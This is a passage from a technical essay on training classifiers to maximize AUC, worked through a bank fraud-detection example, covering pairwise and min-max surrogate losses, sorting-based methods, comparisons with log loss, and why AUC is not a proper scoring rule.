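If the bank trains on 1,000 frauds and 1,000 honest payments, there are a million pairs. A million payments at the live fraud rate include 1,000 frauds and 999,000 honest payments, which make 999 million pairs. Yang and Ying divide the history of AUC training by how researchers handled so many pairs. Until about 2010, most algorithms processed the whole training set at every step. One of them, published in 2004, saved time by pairing each negative with a single positive. From 2011, online methods compared each new case with a stored sample of earlier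 ones. Stochastic methods that need no pairs followed from 2016, and deep networks from about 2020. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) describes later extensions from whole images to individual pixels.

For a neural network, the easiest solution is to compare only the positives and negatives in the current mini-batch, the small sample of cases used for one training step. A batch of 64 frauds and 64 honest payments contains 4,096 pairs, but the program runs the network just 128 times, and the 4,096 subtractions add little computation. If the program draws the 64 positives and 64 negatives at random, the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient over all pairs.

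Each batch has to contain both classes. At the live fraud rate, 88% of random batches of 128 payments would contain no fraud and so no pairs. The program should draw frauds and honest payments separately. This doesn't distort the objective, because a pairwise loss, like AUC, doesn't depend on the class balance. With log loss, the same sampling would change the probabilities the model learns.

How well mini-batch training works depends heavily on the surrogate. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the five losses in the table above on eight image tasks and eight language tasks. Squared hinge usually gave the highest AUC, while hinge sometimes failed badly.

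They explain the difference by how each loss weights pairs. Hinge loss gives equal weight to every pair with a margin below 1. In the five-case example, that includes all six pairs, so the misordered pair gets no extra weight. When every pair in a batch has a margin below 1, the update depends only on the average gradient of the positives' scores and the average gradient of the negatives' scores. If those averages don't point toward fixing the worst errors, nothing else in the hinge loss does. Squared hinge loss gives more weight to worse errors and still ignores pairs that are already well separated.

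Random variation between batches normally helps training escape such a spot, but Chen and colleagues argue that this can fail too. With B positives and B negatives in a batch, the variance of the update usually shrinks as 1/B. In what they call a bad region, the variance of the part of the update that would correct the worst errors can shrink as 1/B² instead. In a simple one-dimensional simulation, 76% of runs escaped with the ordinary amount of noise and 3% with the reduced amount. Real networks only approach this extreme, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it stops training.

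### Squared loss without pairs

Squared loss has a special property that lets a program train on single cases. Let s be the score of a random positive and t the score of a random negative, with averages a and b. First, split the error for a pair into three parts:

1 − s + t = (1 − a + b) − (s − a) + (t − b).

Next, square both sides and average over all pairs. The last two parts each average zero and are independent of each other, so all the cross terms vanish:

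E(1 − s + t)² = Var(s) + Var(t) + (1 − a + b)².

Minimizing squared loss therefore means making the scores within each class similar and moving the two class averages one unit apart. In the five-case example, the terms are 0.040, 0.042 and 0.538. Their sum, 0.62, equals the average of (1 − m)² over the six pairs.

The variances still involve the class averages, which change whenever the model does. But a variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so

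Var(s) = min over a of E(s − a)²,

and likewise for t. The program can treat a and b as two extra parameters and learn them along with the model.

That leaves the squared difference between the class averages. A program can't estimate it one case at a time, because the square of an average isn't the average of the squares. The identity u² = max over α of (2αu − α²) gets around this. The maximum is at α = u, as the derivative 2u − 2α shows. Substituting it gives

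min over the model, a and b, max over α, of E(s − a)² + E(t − b)² + 2α(1 − E(s) + E(t)) − α².

Every expectation is now an average over single cases. A positive contributes (s − a)² − 2αs, and a negative contributes (t − b)² + 2αt. At each step the program adjusts the model, a and b to lower the objective, and α to raise it. Ying, Wen and Lyu published this min-max form in 2016, and other researchers extended it to deep networks a few years later. The published version also includes p, the share of positives in the training data. It uses p only to give both classes equal weight, so the bank doesn't have to guess the live fraud rate.

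The min-max form suits data that arrive one case at a time or are stored on many machines. If each batch can hold enough of both classes, the pairwise form is simpler and allows any surrogate loss.

### The AUC margin loss and LibAUC

*Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2020) identified two faults in squared loss. The first is the negative pull in the earlier table, which draws the scores of a well-separated pair back together. A pair with a margin of 3 has a squared loss of 4, the same as a misordered pair with a margin of −1, so training on easy cases can make the model worse. Squared loss is also sensitive to wrong labels. If a payment with a high score is fraudulent but labeled honest, squared loss pushes its score down hard.

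Their AUC margin loss keeps the two variances but replaces the last term with

max(0, c − a + b)²,

where c is the margin they want between the class averages. In the min-max form, this only requires keeping α from going below zero. Once the averages are more than c apart, the last term is zero and no longer pushes the classes together. A smaller c also weakens the push from wrong labels. With an ensemble of networks trained this way, Yuan and colleagues took first place in a Stanford chest X-ray competition in August 2020.

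The AUC margin loss only partly fixes squared loss's tendency to penalize cases that are already in the right order. It applies the hinge to the class averages and not to each pair, although it is often described as a squared hinge loss. Suppose two positives score 4 and 2 and two negatives both score 0. Every pair has a margin of at least 2, so with a margin setting of 1 the pairwise squared hinge loss is zero. The AUC margin loss is 1 because the positives' scores vary, and training will pull the 4 down toward the 2. The squared loss is higher, at 5.

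With a fully flexible model, the AUC margin loss has the same minimum as squared loss despite its hinge, because the class averages at that minimum are never more than the margin c apart. Any advantage of the AUC margin loss must therefore come from how training proceeds or from the limits of the model. Similarly, if scores are unbounded, doubling c only doubles the best scores. The choice of c matters more when something limits the size of the scores. Yuan and colleagues rescaled the scores in each batch before computing the loss, and they tried values of c from 0.1 to 1.

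They released the method in LibAUC, an open-source library for training on AUC. Later work generalized the objective by allowing other functions of the gap between the class averages. *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator* (2026) uses this general form to train on several tasks at once with a new optimizer.

Yuan and colleagues found that training on AUC from scratch worked on simple image sets but worked less well on X-rays and skin lesions. For those, they first trained the network on log loss, replaced its last layer with random weights, and then trained all the layers on AUC. They guessed that the early layers learn which features to extract better from log loss than from AUC.

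Chen and colleagues give another reason to start with log loss, which is that it removes the worst misorderings. If a positive scores at least M below a negative, then either the positive scores below −M/2 or the negative scores above M/2, and log loss penalizes both. They show that the share of such pairs is at most

(average log loss on positives + average log loss on negatives) / log(1 + e^(M/2)).

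For example, if the two averages add up to 0.4, at most 19% of pairs can be misordered by 4 or more. This argument can't explain the benefit that Yuan and colleagues saw, because their random last layer discarded the ranking learned with log loss. Each explanation could be right for a different version of the procedure.

In 2022 Yuan, Guo, Chawla and Yang merged the two stages into what they called compositional training. Their method minimizes the AUC loss at w − β∇ℓ(w), the parameters that one gradient step on log loss would reach, where w is the current parameters, β is the step size and ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient of log loss. Log loss then continues to shape the features while the AUC loss determines the ranking.

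### Sorting instead of pairing

A program can also compute some pairwise losses exactly, over all pairs, without visiting each pair. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* (2023) does this for squared loss and squared hinge loss. For squared loss, the total over all positives is a quadratic function of the negative's score t:

Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ + t)² = n₁t² + 2t Σᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + Σᵢ(1 − sᵢ)².

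In the five-case example, the quadratic is 2t² + 1.6t + 0.4. Its values at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 2.08, 1.06 and 0.58, which add up to 3.72. Dividing by six gives 0.62 again. The program calculates the three coefficients once and evaluates the quadratic once for each negative, so doubling the data only doubles the computation.

Squared hinge loss needs a sort, because each negative should count only the positives that fail to beat it by the margin. Take a margin of 0.25 and add it to each negative's score, which gives 0.85, 0.55 and 0.35. Then go through all five cases from lowest to highest and update the coefficients at each positive:

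- At 0.35 there are no positives yet, so the loss is 0.
- The positive at 0.4 enters the coefficients.
- At 0.55 the loss from that positive is 0.15² = 0.0225.
- The positive at 0.8 enters.
- At 0.85 the losses from the two positives are 0.45² + 0.05² = 0.205.

The total is 0.2275, and the program did not process the three pairs that already had a large enough margin. Sorting a million payments takes roughly 20 million operations, compared with 999 million pairs at the live fraud rate. Sorting helps most with linear models and small networks that can process very large batches. With a large network, memory usually limits the batch size long before the number of pairs becomes a problem.

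Hillman and Hocking's AUM ("area under the minimum") loss also relies on sorting. The minimum is the smaller of the false positive and false negative counts at each threshold, and AUM is the area under that curve as the threshold moves. A perfect ranking has an AUM of zero because at least one of the counts is zero at every threshold. In the five-case example, both counts are 1 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and one of them is 0 elsewhere, so AUM is 0.2. Gradient descent raises the score of the positive at 0.4, lowers that of the negative at 0.6, and leaves the other three unchanged.

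Hillman and Hocking designed AUM partly for detecting abrupt changes in a sequence of measurements. There the ROC curve can loop back on itself and AUC can even exceed 1, so maximizing it makes little sense. For ordinary classifiers, however, AUM is the same quantity, up to a constant factor, as one that Lyu and Ying (2018), in *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC*, had reached from a different direction:

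min over λ of Σᵢ max(0, λ − sᵢ) + Σⱼ max(0, tⱼ − λ).

The first sum is the area under the false-negative count below the threshold λ, and the second is the area under the false-positive count above it. The best λ is where the two counts cross. At that λ, the two areas add up to the area under the minimum of the two counts.

Lyu and Ying found that shrinking every score toward the same constant reduces their quantity to zero, even though AUC is then only ½. They added terms to the objective to prevent this. AUM equals their quantity, so it needs similar protection, such as a fixed scale for the scores.

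Two recent methods optimize a related quantity instead of AUC itself. A bank that can check only the highest-scoring payments may prefer partial AUC, which covers a limited range of false positive rates and so compares frauds only with the legitimate payments in that range. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) proposes a method for training on it. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) maximizes a concave lower bound on AUC to build scoring systems.

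### A recipe, and how it fails

For a neural network, a reasonable starting point is this:

1. Sample the classes separately, with perhaps 64 cases of each in a batch. Reuse positives if there are too few.
2. Train first on log loss, giving both classes equal weight, and save the result for comparison. A model that someone has already pretrained on a large body of data may not need this stage.
3. Switch to pairwise squared hinge loss on the raw scores. If batches can't hold both classes, use the AUC margin loss.
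4. Start with a margin of 1. If the scores are confined to a fixed range, also try smaller values, down to about 0.1.
5. After each pass through the data, compute AUC on the whole validation set, a set of labeled cases kept out of training. Stop when it hasn't improved for several passes, and keep the model with the highest value.

The surrogate loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it can keep falling as the model spreads its scores out without changing their order. It also helps to record the share of training pairs in the wrong order, which Chen and colleagues call the misranking ratio. On one of their language tasks, training directly on hinge loss gave an average AUC of 71%, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. When they trained on log loss first, the average was 83%. Squared hinge loss reached about 87% without the log loss stage and gained nothing from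 adding it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many batches have no loss to compute | Batches contain only one class | Sample the classes separately |
| The misranking ratio stays high, and runs with different random seeds end far apart | Hinge loss has stalled after a poor start | Use squared hinge, or train on log loss first |
| The loss is near zero but all scores are nearly equal | The loss has no margin, as with AUM | Fix the scale of the scores or add a margin |
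| Well-separated pairs move back together | Plain squared loss | Use squared hinge |
| A few cases dominate every update | Wrong labels, made worse by exponential or squared loss | Check those labels, or use logistic or sigmoid loss |
| Training AUC nears 1 while validation AUC falls | The model has memorized its few positives | Stop earlier or collect more positives |

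## Does training on AUC rank better than training on log loss?

The recipe above saves a copy of the model trained on log loss, so the bank can check whether the AUC stage improved the ranking. In theory there's little room for improvement, because a model that has learned the true probabilities already has the highest possible AUC. But real models only approximate those probabilities, so the benefit of training on AUC depends on how much their errors reduce AUC and whether training on AUC would make that reduction smaller.

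### How much AUC a small excess in log loss can cost

Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, showed that a model whose balanced log loss is close enough to the minimum must have an AUC close to the maximum. Balanced log loss gives the two classes equal total weight. Agarwal (2013), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proved similar bounds without the balancing, for a broad family of losses called strongly proper. A loss is strongly proper if stating a wrong probability raises the expected loss at least in proportion to the square of the error. The rise is exactly the squared error for the Brier score and at least twice that for log loss.

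Deriving the bound for log loss takes three steps. Let q be a case's true probability of being positive, p the model's estimate of q, and R the excess log loss, which is the model's average log loss minus that of the true probabilities.

1. Pick two cases at random, with true probabilities q and q′, where q is the larger. The chance that the first is positive and the second negative is q(1 − q′), and the chance of the reverse is q′(1 − q). The difference is q − q′, which is what a ranking loses by putting these two cases in the wrong order. The shortfall in AUC is the average of this loss over all pairs, counting zero for correctly ordered ones, divided by 2π(1 − π), the share of pairs that contain one positive and one negative.
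2. The model puts the two in the wrong order only if its errors on them add up to at least q − q′. The average loss per pair is therefore at most twice the average of |p − q|.
3. The average of |p − q| is at most the square root of the average of (p − q)², which is at most √(R/2) because log loss is strongly proper.

Putting these together gives

AUC shortfall ≤ √(R/2) / (π(1 − π)).

Suppose the bank trains on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, and the model's log loss is 0.0002 above the minimum. Then √(R/2) is 0.01 and π(1 − π) is 1/4, so the model's AUC is within 0.04 of the best possible. To guarantee an AUC within 0.01, its excess log loss would have to be below 0.0000125. Gao and Zhou's bound for the pairwise logistic loss required an excess below 0.000025 for the same guarantee, so the two bounds are about equally strong.

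For a model trained on live traffic, where π is 0.001, the same excess of 0.0002 gives a bound of 10, which is useless because AUC never exceeds 1. Balancing the classes avoids this problem and doesn't harm the ranking, since the best ranking is the same at every class balance.

The bound works in only one direction, because a model can have a poor log loss and a perfect ranking. In the earlier example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a model reports the square of each one, its excess log loss is 0.114, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.95. The actual shortfall is zero, because squaring keeps the order.

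Agarwal concludes that logistic regression and boosting, which adds up many simple classifiers, approach the best possible AUC as the training data grows without limit. This assumes suitable regularization (a penalty on complicated models) and a model flexible enough to represent any function.

### When the two approaches have the same solution

Training on pairs can lead to the same scores as training on single cases, up to an added constant. The pairwise logistic loss is a log loss for picking the fraud out of a pair, so it is lowest at the true odds for each pair. The odds that the fraud is the first payment are the ratio of the two payments' likelihood ratios, so the log odds are the difference between the logs of those likelihood ratios. The log of the likelihood ratio therefore minimizes the pairwise loss, and so does that score plus any constant. Ordinary log loss is minimized by the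 same score plus one particular constant, log(π/(1 − π)). Because the scores differ only by a constant, the two losses produce the same ranking and the same spacing between cases.

Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, put this in a general framework. They call a pair score decomposable if it can be written as the difference between two single-case scores, and ask whether the best pair score is decomposable. They then use the best possible solutions to show that four popular but quite different-looking approaches have equivalent minimizers.

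Three payments with likelihood ratios of 1, 3 and 9 show what decomposable means. For the pairwise logistic loss, the best margin between neighbors is log 3, and the two margins add up to log 9, the best margin between the first and last payments. For pairwise squared loss, the best margin is 0.5 between neighbors but 0.8 between the first and last, rather than 1, so no set of scores can give every pair its best margin. The solution is a compromise, although with a flexible model it still ranks the payments in the right order.

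For squared loss, though, the agreement extends to limited data and restricted models. Let G be the gap between the average scores of the two classes and V the sum of the two variances. The previous section showed that pairwise squared loss equals V + (1 − G)². Now fit the same model by ordinary least squares, with a target of 1 for frauds and 0 for honest payments, equal weight for the classes and a free constant. Its loss works out to half of V + ½(1 − G)². If the model can rescale its scores, we can choose the best scale for each loss, which leaves

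V / (V + G²) for the pairwise loss and ½V / (2V + G²) for least squares.

When scores are optimally scaled and shifted, pairwise squared loss and class-balanced squared loss both fall as G²/V rises, where G is the gap between the two classes' mean scores and V is the sum of their score variances. Both losses therefore pick the same ranking, without any assumption about the data. A linear model trained on pairwise squared loss could get the same ranking from a balanced least-squares fit. For neural networks, any difference must come from regularization or from how training proceeds.

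Ghanbari and Scheinberg (2018), in *Directly and Efficiently Optimizing Prediction Error and AUC of Linear Classifiers*, derived a formula for the AUC of a linear score when the features in each class follow a normal distribution. If the cases are independent, AUC is Φ(G/√V), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (Their theorem drops a minus sign, so its expression for one minus AUC is really AUC.) When the features in each class are normal, least squares with balanced classes maximizes AUC.

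Ghanbari and Scheinberg maximized the formula by gradient descent on nine artificial data sets, some with 5% or 10% outliers, and got test AUCs of 0.987 to 0.996. Pairwise hinge loss reached only 0.946 to 0.979. They did not compare AUC with log loss. The balanced least-squares fit also maximizes the formula, so beating pairwise hinge loss doesn't require a special method for AUC.

### A case where log loss gives the wrong order

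The guarantees for log loss assume a flexible model. Suppose instead that the bank uses logistic regression with two warning signs, A and B. The model adds one weight to the log odds if A is present and another if B is present. If both are present, it adds both weights, even when the combination should change the log odds by a different amount.

| Warning signs | Frauds | Honest payments | True odds of fraud | Odds fitted by log loss |
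|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 69 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| A only | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B only | 57 | 24 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The fitted odds correspond to weights of log 2 = 0.69 for A and log 4 = 1.39 for B. They imply 33, 5, 54 and 8 frauds in the four rows. These add up to the real totals of 100 frauds overall, 13 among payments with A and 62 among payments with B, as they must at the minimum of log loss.

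A payment with only sign A is riskier than one with only sign B, but the model trained on log loss ranks it lower. Payments with both signs are less risky than either sign alone would suggest, and the model can only account for this by reducing the signs' weights. It reduces A's weight more than B's because half of the payments with A also have B.

The AUC of this model is 0.681. Giving A a larger weight than B puts 8 × 24 = 192 more pairs in the right order and 57 × 2 = 114 more in the wrong order. The net gain of 78 pairs out of 10,000 raises AUC to 0.689, the highest any linear score can reach. A model that could rank the four groups in any order could reach 0.709.

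The best linear score for log loss isn't the best for AUC, but the usual ways of training on AUC don't find the better one either. The pairwise logistic loss has its minimum at weights of 0.66 and 1.38, almost the same as for log loss. Pairwise squared loss gives B more than twice the weight of A. The sigmoid loss is lower for the right order, but it isn't convex, so gradient descent may not reach it.

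Training on log loss can give a much lower AUC than the model could reach. In one example, a model's only feature is 0 for all honest payments, 1 for 90% of frauds and −20 for the other 10%. Ranking payments by this feature gives an AUC of 0.9. But the feature averages −1.1 for frauds and 0 for honest payments, and the sign of a single feature's weight in logistic regression depends only on which class has the higher average. A model trained on log loss therefore ranks payments in reverse, with an AUC of 0.1. Training on the pairwise logistic loss also reverses the ranking, because the slope of that loss at a weight of zero depends on the same two averages.

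### Class balance and scarce data

With a restricted model, the weights learned from log loss also depend on the class balance of the training data. If the bank fitted the two-sign model to live traffic, with one fraud per thousand payments, the weight for A would fall from 0.69 to 0.12 while the weight for B stayed near 1.37. The pairwise weights would not change. With more warning signs, a drop like this could push A below a sign it outranked on balanced data. Training on AUC therefore has an advantage over unweighted log loss, but weighting the classes equally in the log loss removes most of it.

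Scarce data doesn't clearly favor training on AUC. With 100 frauds and 100,000 honest payments, there are ten million pairs to compare, but they contain information about only 100 frauds. If the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, log loss should do slightly better, because minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, and in large samples no other standard method estimates the weights more precisely.

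A large enough neural network can rank its training data almost perfectly when trained on either loss, so the two losses can differ only in how well that ranking generalizes to new cases. The theory above doesn't predict which loss will do better.

### Linear classifiers with the highest possible AUC

Many early experiments found little benefit from training on AUC. This could have meant that little improvement was possible, or that the surrogate losses approximated AUC too crudely to achieve it. Zhou and Skiena (2023), in *Does It Pay to Optimize AUC?*, distinguished between these explanations using AUC-opt, an algorithm that finds the linear classifier with the highest possible AUC on the training data.

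With two features, only the direction of a linear score affects the ranking. As the direction rotates, a positive and a negative swap order only where their scores are equal, so AUC can change at one direction per pair. AUC-opt sorts these directions, calculates AUC once, and then rotates through them, adding or subtracting one pair at a time. Each extra feature multiplies the computation by roughly the number of pairs. Zhou and Skiena prove that maximizing AUC with a linear score is NP-hard when the number of features isn't fixed.

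On a toy data set designed to be difficult, AUC-opt reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for logistic regression and 0.58 for SVM-Perf, an older method for training on AUC. As in the two-sign example, the surrogate for AUC, here SVM-Perf's, did hardly better than log loss.

They then took 50 real data sets, most highly imbalanced, and compressed each to two features with t-SNE, which keeps similar cases close together. They trained on a random half of each data set, tested on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. They tuned every method's settings by cross-validation, so logistic regression was not at a disadvantage. The table shows the number of data sets on which one method had a significantly higher AUC than the other. Balanced logistic regression gives the classes equal weight. SPAUC and SPAM are more recent algorithms for training on AUC.

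| AUC method | Log-loss method | Training data: AUC method better / worse | Test data: AUC method better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-opt | Logistic regression | 20 / 0 | 15 / 2 |
| AUC-opt | Balanced logistic regression | 17 / 0 | 11 / 2 |
| SPAUC | Balanced logistic regression | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| SPAM | Balanced logistic regression | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SVM-Perf | Balanced logistic regression | 0 / 30 | 1 / 29 |

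Even with perfect optimization, training on AUC significantly improved the test ranking on only 11 of the 50 data sets. With three features, AUC-opt beat balanced logistic regression on just 4 training sets. The test counts probably overstate the benefit because the 200 random splits reuse the same cases, so very small differences will be significant in a t-test that treats the splits as independent.

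AUC-opt had no regularization, while logistic regression did. Zhou and Skiena blame this for much of the drop between training and test data, so a regularized version might keep more of its gains. Compressing the data to two features also makes a linear model very restrictive. Training on AUC should help most with restrictive models, so I expect smaller gains from richer ones.

The practical algorithms did no better than balanced logistic regression when Zhou and Skiena used two features, and much worse when they used the data sets' original features. SPAM won on 2 data sets and lost on 37, and SPAUC won on 1 and lost on 37. A linear model trained on a good surrogate should come close to logistic regression, so losses this large suggest that the algorithms had trouble optimizing.

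The results were mixed among nonlinear methods. RankBoost, which boosts on pairs of cases, beat AdaBoost, which boosts on single cases, on 35 data sets and lost on 3. This is the study's best result for pairwise training, and it is surprising because researchers had earlier found the two methods equivalent in theory. But RankBoost beat ordinary gradient boosting on only 16 data sets and lost on 26. Balanced random forests, which don't train on AUC, had the best record overall.

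### Neural networks

The strongest evidence for training on AUC comes from image classification. Yuan and colleagues compared their AUC margin loss with log loss on four standard image collections, from which they randomly removed positives until only 1% of training images were positive. They also tested it on medical images. These are the test AUCs, with DenseNet121 as the network for every task except skin lesions:

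| Task | Positives in training | Log loss | AUC margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1% | 0.718 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 1% | 0.698 | 0.760 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 1% | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1% | 0.588 | 0.614 |
| Tumor tissue | 1% | 0.839 | 0.890 |
| Mammograms | 13% | 0.939 | 0.954 |
| Skin lesions | 7% | 0.929 | 0.936 |

The gains on the first three tasks were larger than the variation between the five training sets for each task. With a smaller network, ResNet20, those three gains shrank to between 0.018 and 0.026, while the gain on CIFAR-100 grew slightly, from 0.026 to 0.033. In the chest X-ray competition that Yuan and colleagues won, their AUC was 0.9305, and the best rival trained on log loss had 0.9299. The test set had only 500 patients, so that difference could easily be chance.

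However, the comparison wasn't equal. On the standard collections, Yuan and colleagues tried five margins and five strengths of an extra regularization term for the AUC margin loss, but used fixed settings for log loss. They also rescaled the scores in each batch for the AUC losses only, which they found improved the results.

On the medical tasks, the AUC models were first trained on log loss, then trained further on AUC. For mammograms and tumor tissue, they had one more pass through the data after five on log loss. For skin lesions, they had 35 more passes, while the log-loss model had 16 in total. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, and training a log-loss model for just as long would have shown how much.

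A more serious problem is that the AUC margin loss gives positives and negatives equal total weight, while Yuan and colleagues describe no such weighting for log loss. With 1% positives, the log loss has 99 times as many terms from negatives as from positives. They also tested focal loss, a version of log loss that concentrates on difficult cases, but the highest class weight they tried favored positives by only 3 to 1. The gains from AUC training could therefore come from ranking pairs, from balancing the classes, or from both. The gains were generally largest where positives were rarest, which fits either explanation.

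Zhu, Wu and Yang (2022), in *Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization*, compared ten AUC losses on twelve data sets of images and molecules, using 14,400 training runs. They used log loss only to pretrain some of the networks, so the benchmark can't show whether AUC losses beat log loss, but it does show how much AUC can change for reasons other than the loss.

On CIFAR-10, adding a sigmoid to the network's output raised the AUC from training on one loss from 0.781 to 0.908. Changing the optimizer raised it for another loss from 0.868 to 0.911. Squared loss computed on pairs and squared loss computed on class averages should lead to the same ranking, but they differed by 0.016 in the final comparison. Each of these choices can change AUC by as much as the gap between training on log loss and training on AUC in Yuan and colleagues' results.

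Very small test sets add more noise. One of the molecule tasks has 97 test molecules, about 1% of them positive, so its AUC depends on the rank of a single molecule. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the average AUC on this task ranged from 0.57 to 0.985 depending on the settings.

For a fair test, the bank would first train a network on log loss with both classes weighted equally. It would then train one copy of that network on AUC and another on more of the same log loss, with the same number of steps and equal tuning effort. If the AUC copy ranks new payments better across several random seeds, the bank should use it. I expect a small gain at most for linear models. For neural networks trained on very few positives, a gain of a few hundredths in AUC is plausible but unproven.

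### Tests at a different class balance

Several of these experiments changed the class balance between training and testing. Yuan and colleagues reduced positives to 1% in the training sets of the standard collections but left the test sets balanced. The share of positives also rose from 1% in training to 50% in testing in their tumor task, and fell from 13% to 4% in their mammogram task. Zhu and colleagues trained on four image collections with 10% positives and tested on 50%. Both groups removed positives at random from the standard collections, so the change there is label shift by construction.

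But they reported only AUC, which label shift leaves unchanged for any fixed model, including one trained on log loss. A balanced test set contains more positives, so it gives a more precise estimate of AUC, but that estimate can't show that a model performs better at the new balance. Zhou and Skiena split their data at random, so their training and test sets had about the same balance. None of the three studies measured how many alarms would be real at the new balance, what the mistakes would cost, or whether the scores could be used as probabilities.

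## Why AUC is not a proper scoring rule

The experiments in the previous section compared rankings, but a bank may also want to read its scores as probabilities. The usual warning is that AUC is not a proper scoring rule, a phrase people use for different claims. Two claims that always hold are that AUC can't be computed for a single case, and that it is the same for the true probabilities as for any other numbers in the same order. A stronger claim, which holds only when the outcomes depend on each other in certain ways, is that ranking cases by their true probabilities can give a lower expected AUC than ranking them wrongly.

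### Grading many forecasts at once

A scoring rule scores one forecast at a time, but AUC compares positives with negatives, so it needs at least one of each. The definition of a proper scoring rule therefore doesn't apply to AUC until we specify what the forecaster reports and which report counts as honest.

Byrne extends the definition to a list of n cases. The outcomes are Y₁ to Yₙ, each 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and the forecaster's beliefs are a probability distribution P over all 2ⁿ possible lists. Even 20 payments have more than a million possible lists, so the forecaster reports only a summary of her beliefs, T(P). A scoring function s(Y, z) grades any report z once the outcomes arrive, with higher grades being better. It is proper for the summary T if

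E[s(Y, z)] ≤ E[s(Y, T(P))] for every report z and every P under consideration,

where the outcomes follow P. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

The summary could be the list of probabilities q₁ to qₙ, where qᵢ is the chance that case i is positive. The average Brier score and the average log loss, with their signs reversed, are strictly proper for this summary. Each term in the average depends on only one forecast, so the forecaster does best by reporting each qᵢ truthfully.

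The summary could also be just the ranking of the cases by those probabilities. If two cases have the same probability, Byrne accepts either order, or a tie, as honest. A scoring function can be strictly proper for the ranking but not for the probabilities, and AUC is at best strictly proper for the ranking.

### AUC ignores increasing transformations

Suppose a forecaster assigns fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 to four payments, and the first two turn out to be frauds. Then suppose she divides all four forecasts by 100.

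| | Original forecasts | Forecasts divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.0675 | 0.492 |
| Log loss | 0.27 | 2.42 |

The smaller forecasts are much worse as probabilities. Their Brier score is about twice the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. But they rank the cases in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUC unchanged. If the true probabilities reach the highest expected AUC for some set of cases, so do their squares and the same probabilities divided by 100. AUC therefore can't be strictly proper for probabilities.

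*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a review of measures for medical AI, illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when that chance is at least 10%. If someone divided ADNEX's probabilities by 100, its AUC wouldn't change, but none of the probabilities would exceed 1%, so doctors using the 10% threshold wouldn't recommend the more extensive surgery to any woman with cancer.

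ADNEX was also miscalibrated. In a study of 894 women, its predicted probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The review's 2024 preprint, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reports that recalibrating the model improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 but left AUC unchanged at 0.911.

For the same reason, the model with the best AUC may not have the best Brier score. When *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compared solar flare forecasts, AUC was only weakly associated with the Brier score but strongly associated with the part of the Brier score that measures discrimination.

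### A wrong ranking with a higher expected AUC

AUC depends only on the ranking, but ranking cases by their true probabilities doesn't always give the highest expected AUC. Byrne found a counterexample with four cases, which could be four payments. Payments 1 and 2 come from the same card. With probability 1/2, a thief copied the card, in which case both are frauds and the other two are honest. Otherwise exactly one payment is a fraud, either payment 3 (with overall probability 7/16) or payment 4 (with overall probability 1/16).

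The four payments have fraud probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16, so the true ranking ties payments 1 and 2 at the top, followed by 3 and then 4. The wrong ranking in the last column moves payment 3 to the top.

| Frauds | Probability | AUC of the true ranking | AUC with payment 3 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

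The expected AUC of the true ranking is 1/2 × 1 + 7/16 × 1/3 = 31/48, or about 0.65. Moving payment 3 to the top raises it to 1/2 × 1/2 + 7/16 × 1 = 33/48, or about 0.69. A forecaster who wants the highest expected AUC should therefore rank payment 3 first, even though she believes that payments 1 and 2 are more likely to be frauds.

This happens because AUC divides the number of correctly ordered pairs by n₁n₀, the number of positives times the number of negatives, which depends on the outcome. If the thief copied the card, there are 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, each worth 1/4, but if payment 3 is the only fraud, there are 1 × 3 = 3 pairs, each worth 1/3. Payment 3 is slightly less likely to be a fraud than payment 1, but when it is, each correctly ordered pair adds more to the AUC.

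Without the division, the true ranking scores higher. It orders 39/16 (about 2.4) pairs correctly on average, compared with 37/16 (about 2.3) for the ranking with payment 3 on top.

To see this in general, let ρᵢ be the number of cases ranked below case i minus the number ranked above it. Add up ρᵢ over the positives. Comparisons between two positives cancel out, which leaves the number of correctly ordered positive–negative pairs minus the number of misordered ones. It follows that

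AUC = ½ + ½ Σᵢ aᵢρᵢ, where aᵢ = Yᵢ / (n₁n₀).

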